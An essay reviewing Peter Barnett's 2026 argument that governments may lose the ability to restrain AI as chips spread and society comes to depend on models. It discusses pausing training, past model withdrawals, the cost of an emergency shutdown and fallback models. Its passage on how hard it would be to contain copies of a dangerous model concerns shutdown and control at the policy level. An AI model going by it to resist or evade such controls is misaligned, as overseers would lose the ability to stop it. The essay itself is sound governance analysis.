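Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait too long. Some of his reasons are technical. Chips could spread to places that nobody tracks, and better methods could let people train dangerous models with fewer chips. Dependence on AI would also make restraint harder politically. As AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, people will notice the immediate losses from restraint more, even if the danger of continuing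 is greater. Investors are also paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

Barnett considers dependence difficult to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. He concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so he wants governments to prepare before they are sure that restraint is necessary. Critics could fairly reply that the same reasoning would justify early action against almost any new technology. This objection is weaker against his recommendations than against a ban, because most of them, such as tracking chips, only keep the option of restraint open.

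He also suggests making restraint less disruptive by stopping the training of more powerful models while letting people keep using the ones they have. A hospital would lose only future improvements, and people rarely campaign as hard for something they have never had. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were similar, and customers hardly noticed them.

But the suggestion works only if existing models are safe enough to keep. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a small group of chips can run it afterwards. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to watch far more computers, and they have no reliable way to prove to each other that every copy is gone. Barnett's plan could make an emergency shutdown less likely to be needed, but it would not help much with carrying one out.

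Some evidence suggests that dependence makes a system harder to withdraw. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues predicted that developers would face more resistance as models gained users and took on more sensitive work. They pointed out that few people relied on Microsoft's Tay or Meta's Galactica when the companies withdrew them. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists that made up facts, after three days. Few people relied on Fable 5 either when it was withdrawn.

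GPT-4o is a partial exception. It became easier to withdraw with time, because OpenAI had improved the substitutes before its second attempt.

Better fallbacks could temporarily reverse the rise in the total loss a shutdown would cause. Suppose the number of people who rely on a model doubles every year. If a new fallback covers 80% of each person's loss, the total falls to a fifth, but growth brings it back to the old level after about 2.3 years (2^2.3 ≈ 5). To keep the total from rising, the uncovered part of each person's loss would have to halve every year. That could happen if safe models kept catching up with the most capable ones, but it would be much harder if customers kept finding work that only the newest model could do.

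Good fallbacks could also encourage dependence. A hospital that trusts its backup may hand more work to the main model and lay off more staff, just as depositors take less care choosing a bank when their deposits are insured. The FDIC deals with this partly by helping to supervise the banks it insures. Regulators who required fallbacks would likewise have to keep checking what the hospital could do without its main model, and make it rehearse again whenever it gave the model more work.
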